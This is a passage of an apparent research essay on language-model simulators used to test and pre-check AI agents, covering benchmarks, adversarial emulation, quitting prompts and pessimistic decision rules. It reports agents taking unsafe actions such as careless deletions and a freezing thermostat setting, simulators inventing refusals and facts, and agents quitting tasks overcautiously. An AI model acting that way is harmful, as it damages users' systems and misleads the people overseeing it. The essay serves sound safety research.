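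GPT-6 Sol often didn't answer long items like these. On 357 of the items that favored Astra most, it declined 285 times, in one case writing that it couldn't "reliably compute" the result. GlobeBench scores declining the same as a confident wrong answer. In a safety test, declining is much better, because the developer at least learns that the simulator couldn't determine the result.

### What the 5.10 percent measures

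Saban and colleagues also grouped the items by how far the effects of the final action reach. When the action changed nothing, the models passed 43.49 percent of the time on average. The average fell to about 27 percent when the action changed only things it named, and to 5.10 percent when it also changed things it didn't name.

The last figure mostly measures performance on long audits like the one about capabilities, not on cases like the accounts one, where a deletion stops a payroll job that the command never mentions. For 953 of the group's 977 items, nearly all of them such audits, the template that produced the item assigned the label, and nobody measured what the action changed. On the 24 items whose effects Saban and colleagues did measure, the models passed 51.88 percent of the time.

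The audits are difficult for other reasons. Nearly all of them depend on events more than 40 turns earlier, and they require long answers in which a single wrong value means failure. GPT-5.5 failed one audit because it gave a balance of −95 instead of −94, which also made the total wrong by one. The other 88 fields were correct. The 5.10 percent figure therefore shows that models rarely complete long audits without a mistake. GlobeBench has only 24 measured items, too few to show whether side effects on unnamed things are unusually hard to predict.

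### Why neither benchmark tests invented state

Both benchmarks give the simulator everything it needs to work out the answer, except for the clock values and generated identifiers in EnvSimBench. EnvSimBench supplies the state directly. GlobeBench puts each item through 12 quality checks. One requires all the information needed for the prediction to be visible, and another uses a model to reject items with a second, equally defensible answer.

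The belief state from the first section makes this precise. In EnvSimBench, the recorded state has a probability of 1, so the simulator has nothing to guess about it. GlobeBench allows several states to fit the history, but its checks are meant to keep an item only if

O(s, a) = o  for every s with b(s) > 0,

which means that every state still possible would produce the same answer. The word "hidden" can be confusing here, because Saban and colleagues use it for facts like the capability of 89, which the system never displays but the history fully determines.

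The accounts case doesn't meet this condition. Before the first query, the table may or may not contain an unused payroll account, and the list the query returns depends on whether it does. GlobeBench's checks should therefore discard the case. EnvSimBench would put the whole table in the prompt, including the payroll account, and test whether the simulator returns the right list. A simulator could get a perfect score on both benchmarks and still invent twelve former employees whenever it isn't given a table. It could also invent tables with a realistic share of payroll accounts but do badly on both benchmarks because it makes arithmetic errors and loses updates.

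The two teams had good reason to exclude such cases. If the history doesn't show whether the payroll account exists, no single answer is correct, and comparing a simulator with one company's table would penalize a reasonable guess. Liu and colleagues say that simulators need separate validation for use where the rules are implicit or no real program is available.

The benchmarks measure transition errors, which are mistakes about what an action does to a state the simulator knows or could work out. These errors matter for invented state too, because a simulator that is given the facts can still predict wrongly. But the benchmark scores don't measure how often a simulator would leave out the account when the prompt doesn't mention it.

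### Do simulators lean toward success?

GlobeBench offers a rough test of whether simulators are too optimistic. The final action succeeds in 1,477 of the items, and the models predicted an error in only 1.21 percent of their answers to these items.

This low rate shows only that the models seldom invented errors. Predicting an error on these items is always wrong, so a perfect simulator and one that always predicted success would both have a rate of zero, and a low rate is not evidence of optimism. It does suggest that the false refusals in EnvSimBench are not typical of simulators in general.

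Optimism would show up in the other 155 items, where the real action fails. The models wrongly predicted success in 6.58 percent of their decisions on these items. In one game, for example, the player had already used up a limit on crafting, but Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the next attempt would work. False successes were about five times as common as false errors, relative to the number of opportunities for each. This is weak evidence that the models lean toward success, because the two sets of items differ. In particular, 89 of the 155 come from a template that replaces a real identifier, such as a file name, with a plausible one that doesn't exist, which encourages this mistake.

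The same template is relevant to the concern that a simulator will assume something exists because an agent requests it. The low rate of false successes suggests that models usually avoid this mistake when the history lets them verify the request, and GlobeBench's checks ensure that it does. The result doesn't show what a simulator does when its record is empty, especially if it is prompted, as Gecko's is, to return realistic values.

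These rates also miss the kind of optimism in the accounts case, where the query and the deletion succeed in both the real system and the simulation. In GlobeBench, the incomplete list would count as a correct prediction of success with the wrong state. This type made up about 68 percent of all failures on the 1,477 items. The classification doesn't show whether the wrong states made things look better or worse than they were.

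The robot video in *MiraBench*, which showed a failed lift as a success, is a clearer example of a bias toward success. But the proposed cause, training data made up mostly of successful attempts, may not apply to language models. Internet text contains many error messages, bug reports and complaints about failed commands, so language models are trained on plenty of failures. A language model can also return an error in one line of text, whereas a video model has to depict a failed grasp in physical detail. The invented refusals in EnvSimBench also show that text simulators can err in the opposite direction.

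The bias could still arise in a text simulator if developers trained it only on successful recorded agent runs, because it would then have few examples of failure.

### When trained simulators are faithful

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to simulate five text environments. They trained on recorded runs from each environment, keeping both successful and failed ones, and used 40,000 to 70,000 runs for most environments. They then tested whether the model's next response exactly matched the real environment's.

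| Environment | Full initial state supplied? | Best prompted model | Trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Yes | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | Yes | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | No | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | No | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to online services) | No | 0.0% | 48.9% |

Training made the simulator more accurate in every environment, but it was nearly perfect only in the two where Li and colleagues supplied the full initial state. We would expect this if missing facts were a major source of error. In ALFWorld, for instance, the full state includes the contents of a closed drawer, so the simulator doesn't have to make them up when the agent opens it. In WebShop, it has to make up some of the products that a search returns.

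However, the comparison isn't controlled, because the environments differ in other ways. TextWorld can describe the same situation in several wordings, so an exact match understates accuracy there. StableToolBench's replies are very varied, and even a simulator with all the facts might word a reply differently. A fairer test would train two simulators on the same environment and give only one of them the initial state.

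WebShop and StableToolBench come closer to testing invented state than EnvSimBench or GlobeBench do, because their simulators must sometimes supply facts they weren't given. But the scores count a wrong product, a wrong price and an unexpected phrase as the same failure, and they don't show whether the simulator left out unusual records more often than common ones.

Other attempts to train simulators have been less successful. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on programs outside its training data. It got the state right in 45.3 percent of EnvSimBench samples, only three points more than the best general model. In GlobeBench, the trained simulator Qwen-AgentWorld passed 14.46 percent of items and ranked 15th of 20. A simulator built by Patronus AI, the company behind GlobeBench, ranked 19th. The near-perfect scores in *From Word to World* may therefore depend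 on training a separate simulator for each environment, which requires thousands of runs in the real one. A developer who can collect that many runs already has a working environment to test in, although a simulator may still be cheaper or easier to run at scale.

Li and colleagues also tested whether small errors build up over a whole run. They had seven agents attempt tasks in the simulator, then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. With the trained Qwen simulator, average success rates in the simulator and on replay differed by about one percentage point or less in ALFWorld and SciWorld. In TextWorld, success fell from 99.9 percent in the simulator to 91.6 percent on replay, and in WebShop it fell from 21.8 to 20.1 percent.

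The averages hide some large differences between agents. GPT-4o-mini completed every TextWorld task in the simulator, but only 69.4 percent of those runs worked when replayed in the real game. When it played the real game directly, it completed 97.4 percent of tasks. Its simulated plans probably relied on details the simulator got wrong, and a replay gives the agent no chance to notice and adjust. The simulated runs understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance in SciWorld, where it succeeded in 45.6 percent of simulated runs and 58.0 percent of replays.

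## Does adversarial or pessimistic emulation correct the problem?

If a simulator tends to invent harmless states, a developer can instruct it to invent harmful ones, in one of two ways. Adversarial emulation creates conditions in which the agent is likely to fail, which is useful for testing. Pessimistic emulation helps decide whether a proposed action should run by evaluating its outcome in the worst, or one of the worst, of the states that fit the observations.

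Let V(a, s) be the value of taking action a when the true state is s, and let P be the set of states that count as plausible. An adversarial test keeps the agent's policy π fixed and looks for

s* = the s in P with the lowest V(π, s).

A pessimistic check compares the available actions and picks

a* = the a whose lowest V(a, s), over every s in P, is highest.

A test can use rarer states than a check can, because a developer loses little by learning that the agent would mishandle a very rare state, whereas every false alarm from a check stops useful work.

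For the same reason, the failure rate in an adversarial test doesn't estimate how often the agent will do damage. Suppose an agent deletes any unused payroll account, and one company in a hundred has one. The agent would fail every adversarial run that included the account but harm only 1 percent of companies.

### Where the simulator gets its hazards

According to Bonagiri and colleagues, ToolEmu's adversarial simulator uses each test case's notes on what the instruction leaves out and which actions would be risky, so it doesn't have to identify the risks itself. The safety grader receives the same notes, so both can miss a hazard that the notes omit.

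*SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two GPT-4o simulators to generate safety training data. The standard simulator writes its reply from the tool descriptions, the user's instruction, the history and the current action. The adversarial simulator also receives a description of the task's potential risks and is instructed to induce the agent to cause them.

In one example, a user asks the agent to post the contents of a file to Twitter. The standard simulator fills the file with a cheerful sentence about finding joy in small moments, while the adversarial simulator fills it with the writer's pay and an insult aimed at a colleague.

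Another example is closer to the accounts case. A user asks the agent to delete three notes named "financialReport". According to the risk description, there may be more than three, and the simulated search returns four notes with exactly that name and a fifth with a similar one. GPT-4 decides to delete the first three. A typical reply would have listed only three notes, and the mistake would not have been visible.

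Here the risk description practically states the hidden fact. GPT-4o also writes these descriptions, from a set of tools and a type of risk such as data loss, so no person has to foresee each hazard. But GPT-4o's description still has to include the relevant hazard. For the accounts task, if the description warned that one of the unused accounts runs a scheduled job, the simulator would probably include the payroll account. If it instead warned that an employee might be on leave, the test would still be useful, but the payroll account could easily be missing.

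Both of SafeAgent's prompts also forbid the simulator from denying a tool call, except for errors listed in the tool's description. This avoids the invented refusals described earlier, but as in ToolEmu, leaving out a real system's safeguards may cause some false alarms.

### SafeAgent's results

To collect training data, Zhou and colleagues let an agent act in the simulation until an evaluator model judged its next action unsafe. Another model then explained what was wrong, and the agent tried again until the evaluator accepted its action. They fine-tuned four open models on the accepted actions.

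The evaluation used 50 scenarios derived from ToolEmu's tasks, 50 new ones, and 32 cases that three annotators had identified by working with terminal commands on real systems. The table gives the percentage of cases each model handled safely before and after training.

| Model | ToolEmu tasks | New simulated tasks | Real terminal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0 → 58.0 | 12.0 → 62.0 | 31.3 → 62.5 |
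| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0 → 64.0 | 16.3 → 64.0 | 37.5 → 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0 → 74.0 | 20.0 → 68.0 | 28.1 → 59.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 36.0 → 78.0 | 26.5 → 76.0 | 46.9 → 71.9 |

The scores before training were low partly because Zhou and colleagues took each simulated scenario from a run that had led to an unsafe action. The real terminal cases are better evidence because their hazards came from outside the simulator. The gains there were smaller but still large, at 25 to 31 percentage points compared with 38 to 50 in simulation. With only 32 cases, that is eight to ten more safe answers per model.

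None of this shows that the adversarial simulator caused the improvement, which could have come mainly from the evaluator's corrections. Zhou and colleagues never compare the adversarial simulator with the standard one, either by training on data from only one of them or by counting the failures each exposed.

Many failures may not require a hostile environment. Only 18 percent of the ToolEmu scenarios and 26 percent of the new ones had a history containing an attack, such as an email with a phishing link. But these figures don't measure how much the adversarial simulator contributed, because they exclude ordinary-looking complications, such as an extra note with the same name. The standard simulator isn't a clean baseline for typical state either, since one example in its prompt is a meeting note that gives the password to an office safe.

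Human reviewers judged that the trained models met the user's requirements in 72 to 100 percent of runs, compared with 30 to 88 percent before training. However, both test sets contain only risky scenarios, so the result doesn't show how often a trained agent would interrupt a safe task.

### Letting the agent quit

The same limitation affects a more direct test of caution. Bonagiri and colleagues ran 12 models on ToolEmu's 144 tasks in adversarial mode, with three versions of the agent's prompt. The first didn't mention quitting, and the second said the agent could quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely, unless it could first gather that information safely.

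With the third prompt, safety rose by an average of 0.40 points on ToolEmu's scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. Just mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17. The effect varied widely between models.

| Model | Safety, no quit option | Safety, told when to quit | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
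| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

Average helpfulness fell only a little, partly because several open models seldom quit and became slightly more helpful. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 points and helpfulness fell by about 0.10, which is still a good tradeoff.

Surprisingly, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 percent of the tasks and remained almost as helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway, which fits Claude's original helpfulness score of only 1.05. But quitting is often the right response in these tasks, because every instruction is incomplete and the simulator exploits the gap. In an ordinary cleanup with no payroll account on the list, quitting would leave the work undone. The study has no harmless tasks, so it doesn't measure how much helpfulness would be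 lost this way.

The study also used one model, Qwen3-32B, for both the simulator and the graders, so a hazard that this model tends to overlook could be missing from both the simulation and the score. The quitting instruction is less vulnerable to this problem because it names no particular hazard. An agent that stops because it doesn't know what thirteen accounts are for would protect the payroll account even if no simulator had ever invented one.

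### Three rules for the same deletion

A pre-action check needs a rule for turning possible outcomes into a decision. The usual rule is to maximize expected value, the average outcome weighted by probability:

choose a to maximize the sum of b(s) · V(a, s) over every s.

The worst-case rule chooses the action whose worst outcome in the plausible set P is best, regardless of how probable that outcome is. A compromise is to maximize the average over the worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5 percent. In finance, this average is called conditional value at risk.

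In the earlier example, a successful cleanup was worth 1 unit and a missed payroll cost 50. Suppose that the chance of a live payroll account on the list is now 1 percent. The expected value of deleting everything is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−50) = +0.49.

The worst case is −50. The worst 5 percent of cases consist of the 1 percent in which payroll fails and another 4 percent in which the cleanup succeeds, so their average is

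(0.01 × (−50) + 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = −9.2.

Doing nothing is worth 0, so both pessimistic rules block a deletion that is worth making on average. But the agent can also run the lookup described earlier, which lowers the payoff by 0.1 units and stops the deletion if it finds a live service account.

| Choice | Expected value | Worst case | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | +0.49 | −50 | −9.2 |
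| Look up first | +0.89 | −0.1 | +0.70 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Looking first is best on average and by the worst-5-percent rule. The strict worst-case rule still favors doing nothing, so it can block even a harmless step that would settle the question. This is because the lookup might find a payroll account, and the effort spent on it would then lead to no cleanup.

As long as the chance of payroll failing is below 5 percent, the worst-5-percent rule gives the same result as multiplying that chance by 20 and then taking the expected value. The deletion therefore passes only if the chance is below about 0.1 percent, compared with about 2 percent under the ordinary expected value.

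This multiplication can compensate for a simulator that underestimates a hazard, as long as the underestimate isn't too large. If the true chance is 10 percent and the simulator puts it at 0.1 percent, the rule still blocks the deletion, though barely. If the simulator puts it at 0.05 percent, the worst-5-percent average is +0.49 and the deletion runs. If the simulator leaves the account out, the simulated chance is zero and stays zero when multiplied by 20.

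### Pessimism with a guarantee

These rules have a longer history in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to earn rewards. Much of that research uses Markov decision processes, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe work from 2005 by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui on a robust version, in which the agent knows these probabilities only within some tolerance and plans for the worst values in that range.

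Cohen and Hutter object that this method assumes the agent knows the approximate probabilities everywhere. To learn them, the agent would have to observe every failure that the method is supposed to avoid. In the accounts case, it would need to know roughly what happens after someone deletes a payroll account, so presumably someone must already have deleted one.

A second approach penalizes the agent for entering situations that its model knows little about. It addresses a danger that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, also describe: an optimizer tends to favor the actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a model of the environment on a fixed set of recordings, then train an agent inside that model. For each state and action, they replace the predicted reward r with

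r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u is an estimate of the model's error and λ determines how much reward that error costs.

If the error estimate u is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action, the agent's total reward in the penalized model can't exceed its expected reward in the real environment. Optimizing the penalized reward therefore raises a lower bound on the real reward, but that bound can be very low. If rewards never exceed 1 and the agent discounts each further step by 1 percent, Yu and colleagues' most general assumption gives a penalty weight λ of 99. An estimated error of 0.01 then lowers the reward for a step by 0.99, nearly the most the agent could earn in that step.

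The guarantee also requires an error bound. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that nobody can check this bound directly, because the true dynamics are unknown. In practice, Yu and colleagues train several models and estimate the error by the largest spread that any of them predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they let the user choose λ.

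The penalty often works anyway. In 11 of 12 standard tests, MOPO had a higher average score than a similar method without the penalty. The difference was largest when a simulated four-legged robot had to run in a new direction, where MOPO scored 2,531 and the unpenalized method scored 14. The exception was a test with a hopping robot whose recordings included expert behavior. MOPO scored 24 there, the unpenalized method scored 56, and copying the recordings scored 112.

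According to Yu and colleagues, a related method called MOReL ends a simulated run when the model's uncertainty exceeds a hard threshold, whereas MOPO allows a few uncertain steps if the reward is high enough. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) reports a later use of a MOPO-style penalty for real robots.

Cohen and Hutter's own proposal comes closest to handling a hazard that nobody has identified. Their idealized agent assigns probabilities to a huge set of possible worlds and updates them as it observes more. It selects the most probable worlds until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, β, then picks the policy with the best worst-case value across those worlds. A mentor chooses the action instead if the mentor seems likely to do much better or if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

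The proof uses a clever construction. For any event E that has never happened, the set contains a world identical to the real one except that all rewards stop forever once E occurs. No past observation can rule this world out, because the two worlds have behaved identically so far. If β is high enough to include it, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The chance that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

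1 − (1 − β) / w,

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to the world in which E is disastrous.

For the accounts, E could be the first deletion of an account that a scheduled job depends on. Neither the designers nor the mentor would have to describe this event in advance. However, if w were one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee would require β to be at least 99.999999 percent. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act for a long initial period could make the effective value of w much larger.

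The result also requires the set to contain the true world and a disastrous version for every event the guarantee covers. Protection from a given disaster depends on a mentor who wouldn't cause it. Cohen and Hutter don't offer a practical algorithm for a powerful agent, because the calculation is intractable unless the set of worlds is very simple.

### What a prompted simulator lacks

A developer might ask a language model for the worst plausible consequence of deleting thirteen accounts. The model writes one scenario, or perhaps ten, but the real state may not be among them. If the model gives probabilities, they may not come from consistent updating on the evidence. Cohen and Hutter's agent starts with a set of possible worlds that already includes the disastrous one, whereas a prompted simulator includes it only if the model writes it down.

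MOPO's error estimate is also hard to reproduce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that disagreement between models is useful in model-based reinforcement learning because it reflects uncertainty caused by a lack of data. Several language models could simulate the accounts table, with a penalty when they disagree, but this would miss any wrong assumption they share. If every model wrongly lists twelve former employees, the penalty is zero despite the error. Agreement would therefore be weak evidence of safety, though disagreement would still be a good reason to investigate.

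The choice of which states count as plausible can matter more than the rule. The worst case of −50 in the table assumes that the set includes the payroll account. Suppose the check instead uses Cohen and Hutter's method with a β of 95 percent and considers only two states. The ordinary table has a probability of 99 percent, which exceeds β by itself, so the check leaves out the payroll account and approves the deletion. It would block the deletion only if β were 99 percent or more. At the other extreme, a set containing every conceivable outcome would include a disaster after almost any action.

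### Hazards the model wouldn't expect

A prompt that asks for hazards can bring out knowledge that a model doesn't otherwise use. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to set the temperature in a baby's room to 0 degrees Celsius, and GPT-4o does so. When GPT-4o acts as the evaluator, it identifies the risk of hypothermia. A simulator can therefore produce more than its first, typical answer.

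However, the evaluator's prompt mentioned physical health as a possible risk. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only GPT-4 judged safety better than chance without such a hint, though newer models may well do better. SafeAgent's reflection step is somewhat encouraging because the model that explains what was wrong with an action doesn't receive the risk description. After five rounds of its advice, the agent acted safely more than 80 percent of the time. But an evaluator that had the description had already told that model the action was unsafe.

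Hints can also narrow the range of risks a simulator generates. SafeAgent's adversarial prompt gives sensitive, private and toxic content as examples of risky output. These examples suit an agent that posts to Twitter, but they could easily steer the simulator away from less obvious risks, such as an ordinary-looking account that runs payroll.

One reply is to generate many different risk descriptions. SafeAgent could produce a thousand scenarios for around $100, at about 10 cents each. This helps if the descriptions differ, but repeated draws from one model may keep producing the same few hazards, for the same reason that resampling a simulated table may never produce the payroll account. People and records outside the model would be a better source. An administrator who remembers the last failed payroll could write the missing description in a minute, and a company's incident reports could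 supply others.

Another reply is that the agent may not need to see every hazard if it learns a general habit. When Zhou and colleagues left two types of risk out of the training data, the trained models did 28 percent better than untrained ones on those types, and only 2.3 to 3.6 percent worse than models trained on the full data. An agent that learns to confirm before deleting duplicate notes might also confirm before deleting accounts. However, the omitted risks came from the same generator as the others, so the result doesn't show how well the habit works against hazards the generator would never produce.

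Identifying the right hazard may not be enough to stop the agent, either. Zhou and colleagues also put each task's potential risks in the agent's prompt. On the ToolEmu tasks, this raised the share of safe actions by at most 8 percentage points for any of the eight models, and it didn't help Gemini 1.5. The gains were often larger on the new tasks, but no model exceeded 42 percent. Enforcing a condition in code may therefore protect more reliably against a hazard the simulator finds than warning the agent about it.

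### What a false alarm costs

A pessimistic check can look good if we count only the harm it prevents. Zhou and colleagues note that an agent that immediately ends every task is perfectly safe but useless, much like an agent under the inverted guard described earlier. According to Cohen and Hutter, a 2003 experiment by Gaskett also found that planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

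If an alarm triggers a lookup instead of blocking the deletion, a false alarm loses 0.1 units rather than the value of the whole cleanup. With a 1 percent chance that an account is a payroll account, the check could then raise an alarm every time, be wrong in 99 cases out of 100, and still do better than deleting without a check.

Pessimistic emulation is most useful for suggesting things to check. An imagined disaster can suggest a worthwhile check even if it is improbable or false. The answer then comes from the company's own records, so the simulator's poor sense of probability matters much less.

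Skipping the simulation and always reading the relevant records would take even less work. A company could require a lookup of every account's owner and purpose before any deletion, which would reveal the payroll account without anyone having to imagine it. But this rule covers only the hazards its author foresaw. For an unfamiliar action, the agent may have access to thousands of records and no indication of which ones matter, and a simulator that generates specific possible failures could narrow the search.

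When the records don't contain the answer, the agent has to ask a person, and how it asks matters. Cohen and Hutter point out that someone who would never cause a disaster may still fail to recognize the steps that lead to one. An administrator shown thirteen account numbers might approve the deletion, but might have checked what each account was for if they had done the cleanup themselves.

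## Can a simulator be kept from inventing facts?

When an agent asks about an account that nobody has specified, the simulator has to return something. Gecko's rules require it to make up realistic values, and Snowglobe generates the details missing from a partial seed state. Other simulators report that the account doesn't exist, return an error, consult a fictional company built in advance, give a probability, or read the real system. Some of these still invent facts but do so earlier, which helps because a person can inspect the facts before the agent relies on them.

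### Treating the record as complete

Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026), in *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, introduce StateGen, a PayPal system that produces practice conversations for training agents. Each conversation starts from a scenario listing the facts in the simulated backend, such as balances and past transactions. One language model writes the tools' replies, and another, the state manager, keeps the record of facts up to date. If S is the record, a the agent's call and r the reply, then

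rₜ = Tool(Sₜ₋₁, aₜ)  and  Sₜ = Manager(Sₜ₋₁, aₜ, rₜ).

Under StateGen's "backend is truth" rule, a fact belongs in the record only if the scenario contained it or an authorized tool call created it. An agent that looks up a missing transaction should therefore get an error. This is Reiter's closed-world assumption, and it is sound here because there is no real bank outside the scenario that could hold other transactions.

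However, only a prompt enforces the rule. Khedar and colleagues acknowledge that the state manager is "still an LLM, not a database" and may mishandle complex updates. In their published algorithm, nothing checks a reply before the agent reads it, so the manager can keep an invented transaction out of the record, but the agent will already have read it. The simulator will probably invent facts sometimes, since the models Liu and colleagues tested made up refusals even with the full state in their prompt.

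StateGen's average score for avoiding tool-call hallucinations was 9.66 out of 10 over 49,331 conversations. A language model assigned the scores, which Khedar and colleagues haven't calibrated against human ratings. On two sets of customer-relations conversations, the averages were lower, at 8.62 and 7.93.

The scoring criterion is whether the *agent* invented tool calls, parameters or results. If the simulator made up a transaction and the agent repeated it accurately, the agent could still score 10. The judge would have trouble spotting the invention because it reads the transcript and the expected final state but not the running record. Khedar and colleagues report no comparison without the state manager, so we can't tell how much the rule contributed.

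The rule doesn't cover where the scenario's own facts come from. Khedar and colleagues describe scenarios written by language models as "fast but unreliable", and they use automated checks to catch contradictions, such as a customer disputing a charge that isn't in the backend. A scenario with twelve former employees and no payroll account contains no contradictions, so it would probably pass. But an administrator could read the scenario before the test and add the missing account.

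### Replaying recorded calls

*Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulator from recorded calls to real online tools. A language model first explored 993 tools on 240 public servers, and Firefly stored every call with the tool's reply. When an agent later makes an identical call, Firefly returns the stored reply.

If the call is only similar to recorded ones, a language model compares it with the closest recordings. It returns a stored reply if the two calls mean the same thing, such as when they differ only in whether a search term is plural. For a minor difference, such as the file format, it writes a new reply based on the recordings. For anything else, it returns an error. Lu and colleagues counted the outcomes of 124,765 calls.

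| What the agent received | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| The stored reply to an identical call | 33.1% |
| A stored reply that the model judged equivalent | 18.4% |
| A new reply from the model | 13.8% |
| An error | 34.7% |

A reported 78.9 percent of the non-error responses that reached agents were byte-identical replays of real ones. Of all calls, including those that ended in errors, 51.5 percent received a real response.

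Firefly's error is close in meaning to "unknown" under the open-world assumption, although an agent could misread it as proof that something doesn't exist. Returning an error works well for training because Lu and colleagues built each task from recorded calls, so an agent seldom needs to make a call unlike any recording. In a safety test, however, a careful agent may make a call that nobody recorded, such as asking which scheduled jobs use an account, and it would get an error.

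Replay also works poorly for actions that change something. Lu and colleagues kept only servers that store nothing between calls and need no user login, which rules out account deletion. If a company recorded its own accounts system anyway, the query for unused accounts would return the real thirteen rows, including the payroll account. But an exact replay would return the same thirteen rows even after the agent had deleted those accounts.

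### Generating the whole company first

*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) generates an entire fictional company before the agent starts. Its program uses a short specification and a random seed to build one graph of employees, customers, sales, support tickets and other records. Simulators of 66 business products, including Salesforce, Slack and Zendesk, each show the part of the graph that the real product would hold.

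The same seed always produces the same company, and the simulators serve its records without making up their own. Whether an account exists therefore can't depend on the order of the agent's queries, as it could in the run where the simulator gave `svc-payroll` a recent login. A search for something the company doesn't have returns nothing, and the agent can correctly treat that thing as absent. Some of the agent's tasks test this by asking for figures that no system stores, and the right answer is that the question can't be answered.

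The generator described in *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues, 2026) adds irregularities on purpose. Some customers have duplicate records in the sales system, some former employees still own records, and service accounts appear among the users. The paper reports that the generator plants flaws such as duplicates and empty fields in 3 percent of records.

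This is much better than a tidy table of former employees, but the proportions are still assumptions. The generator relies on 13 reference targets, such as the mix of ticket priorities and the distribution of deal sizes. Three are estimates without a source, and none concerns service accounts or login dates. The average realism score across 23 companies rose from 60.3 to 99.1 with the improved generator. However, the scorecard uses the same targets as the generator, so it can't detect a wrong target, as Gruenbaum and colleagues acknowledge.

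An agent may also overlook a hazard that the company does contain. When Gruenbaum and colleagues gave nine models 33 questions about one generated company, overall accuracy ranged from 42.4 to 76.8 percent. The models averaged 92.6 percent on simple filtering, which is enough to find unused accounts. They averaged 39.6 percent on questions that combined several systems and 3.7 percent on those that needed a chain of lookups. Connecting an account in one system to a payroll job in another would require the skills the models did poorly on. However, one company is a small sample, and some runs ended before the model answered.

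### Stating the uncertainty

Simulated futures don't show whether a risk comes from doubt about the present or from randomness in what follows, which is why Kumar and colleagues let the agent query the simulator's belief directly. In the accounts case, the chance that the deletion stops payroll is

Pr(failure | h, a) = the sum of b(s) · Pr(failure | s, a) over every s.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a payroll account is on the list, and deleting that account would certainly stop payroll. Deleting everything on the list then has a 10 percent chance of stopping payroll. Now suppose the agent knows that the account is on the list, but payroll has a backup login that works nine times out of ten. The chance of stopping payroll is again 10 percent, so a batch of simulated futures would look the same in both cases. A lookup is worth making in the first case because it would show whether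 the account is on the list, but it can't predict whether the backup login will work in the second.

Kumar and colleagues' model accepts two separate kinds of request. The agent can propose an action and get a prediction, or ask about the present, such as where an object is, and get the possible places ranked by probability. When the agent searches a place and doesn't find the object, the model sets that place's probability to zero and rescales the rest.

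In tests of the idea, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Sonnet 4.6 played three text games, which involved household tasks, school science experiments and navigation on a grid. Each model played with no help, with belief queries, with a tool that checked whether an action was valid, or with both the queries and the tool. Agents with both did better than unaided agents in every case. Sonnet gained little in the household and science games, which it had nearly mastered without help, and more in the grid game.

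To check whether the gains came simply from having a record of what the agent had already seen, Kumar and colleagues tested a version for Llama and Qwen that kept this record but reported unseen objects only as "not yet observed". The full belief did consistently better. In another test, they made some hiding places much more likely than others. Agents given the probabilities found objects sooner than agents given only a list of possible places, although both eventually completed about as many tasks.

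In one household task, Sonnet had to heat an egg that the game had placed in a garbage can. With only the validity checker, it searched the fridge, cabinets and other places until it ran out of moves. With belief queries, it also began with the likelier places, but the garbage can was on its list of possibilities, so it could correct its default assumption and find the egg there.

But the belief was correct because Kumar and colleagues wrote it by hand from the game's rules for where objects can start, and a company has no equivalent set of rules. If the belief gives zero probability to a payroll account being among the unused ones, ordinary updating can never raise that probability. The experiments therefore show that an accurate belief is useful to an agent, but they don't show how a simulator would acquire one.

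### Consistent with the record, wrong about the company

A simulator can agree perfectly with its record and still be wrong about the company. If R is the record and s is the company's real state, consistency requires

o = O(R, a),

while truth requires

o = O(s, a).

The two replies are certain to match only if R and s agree on everything that affects the replies. StateGen's rule and Era by Eon's graph keep the replies faithful to R, but neither connects R to the state of any real company.

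A grounded simulator, whose replies must agree with a record, can make a missing hazard harder to find. A simulator that invents a new table for each run might include a payroll account in some of them, whereas an account missing from a fixed record will be missing from every run. A developer can restore some variety by changing the record between runs, for instance with a new seed in Era by Eon.

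Agreement with real records can also mislead. Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, studied programs that language models had written to simulate processes such as loan applications. In the recorded loan history, every applicant took exactly one day to complete a form. One program reproduced this history perfectly, but it ignored the recorded durations and always used one day. For a hypothetical applicant who finished in one second, its answer was a full day late.

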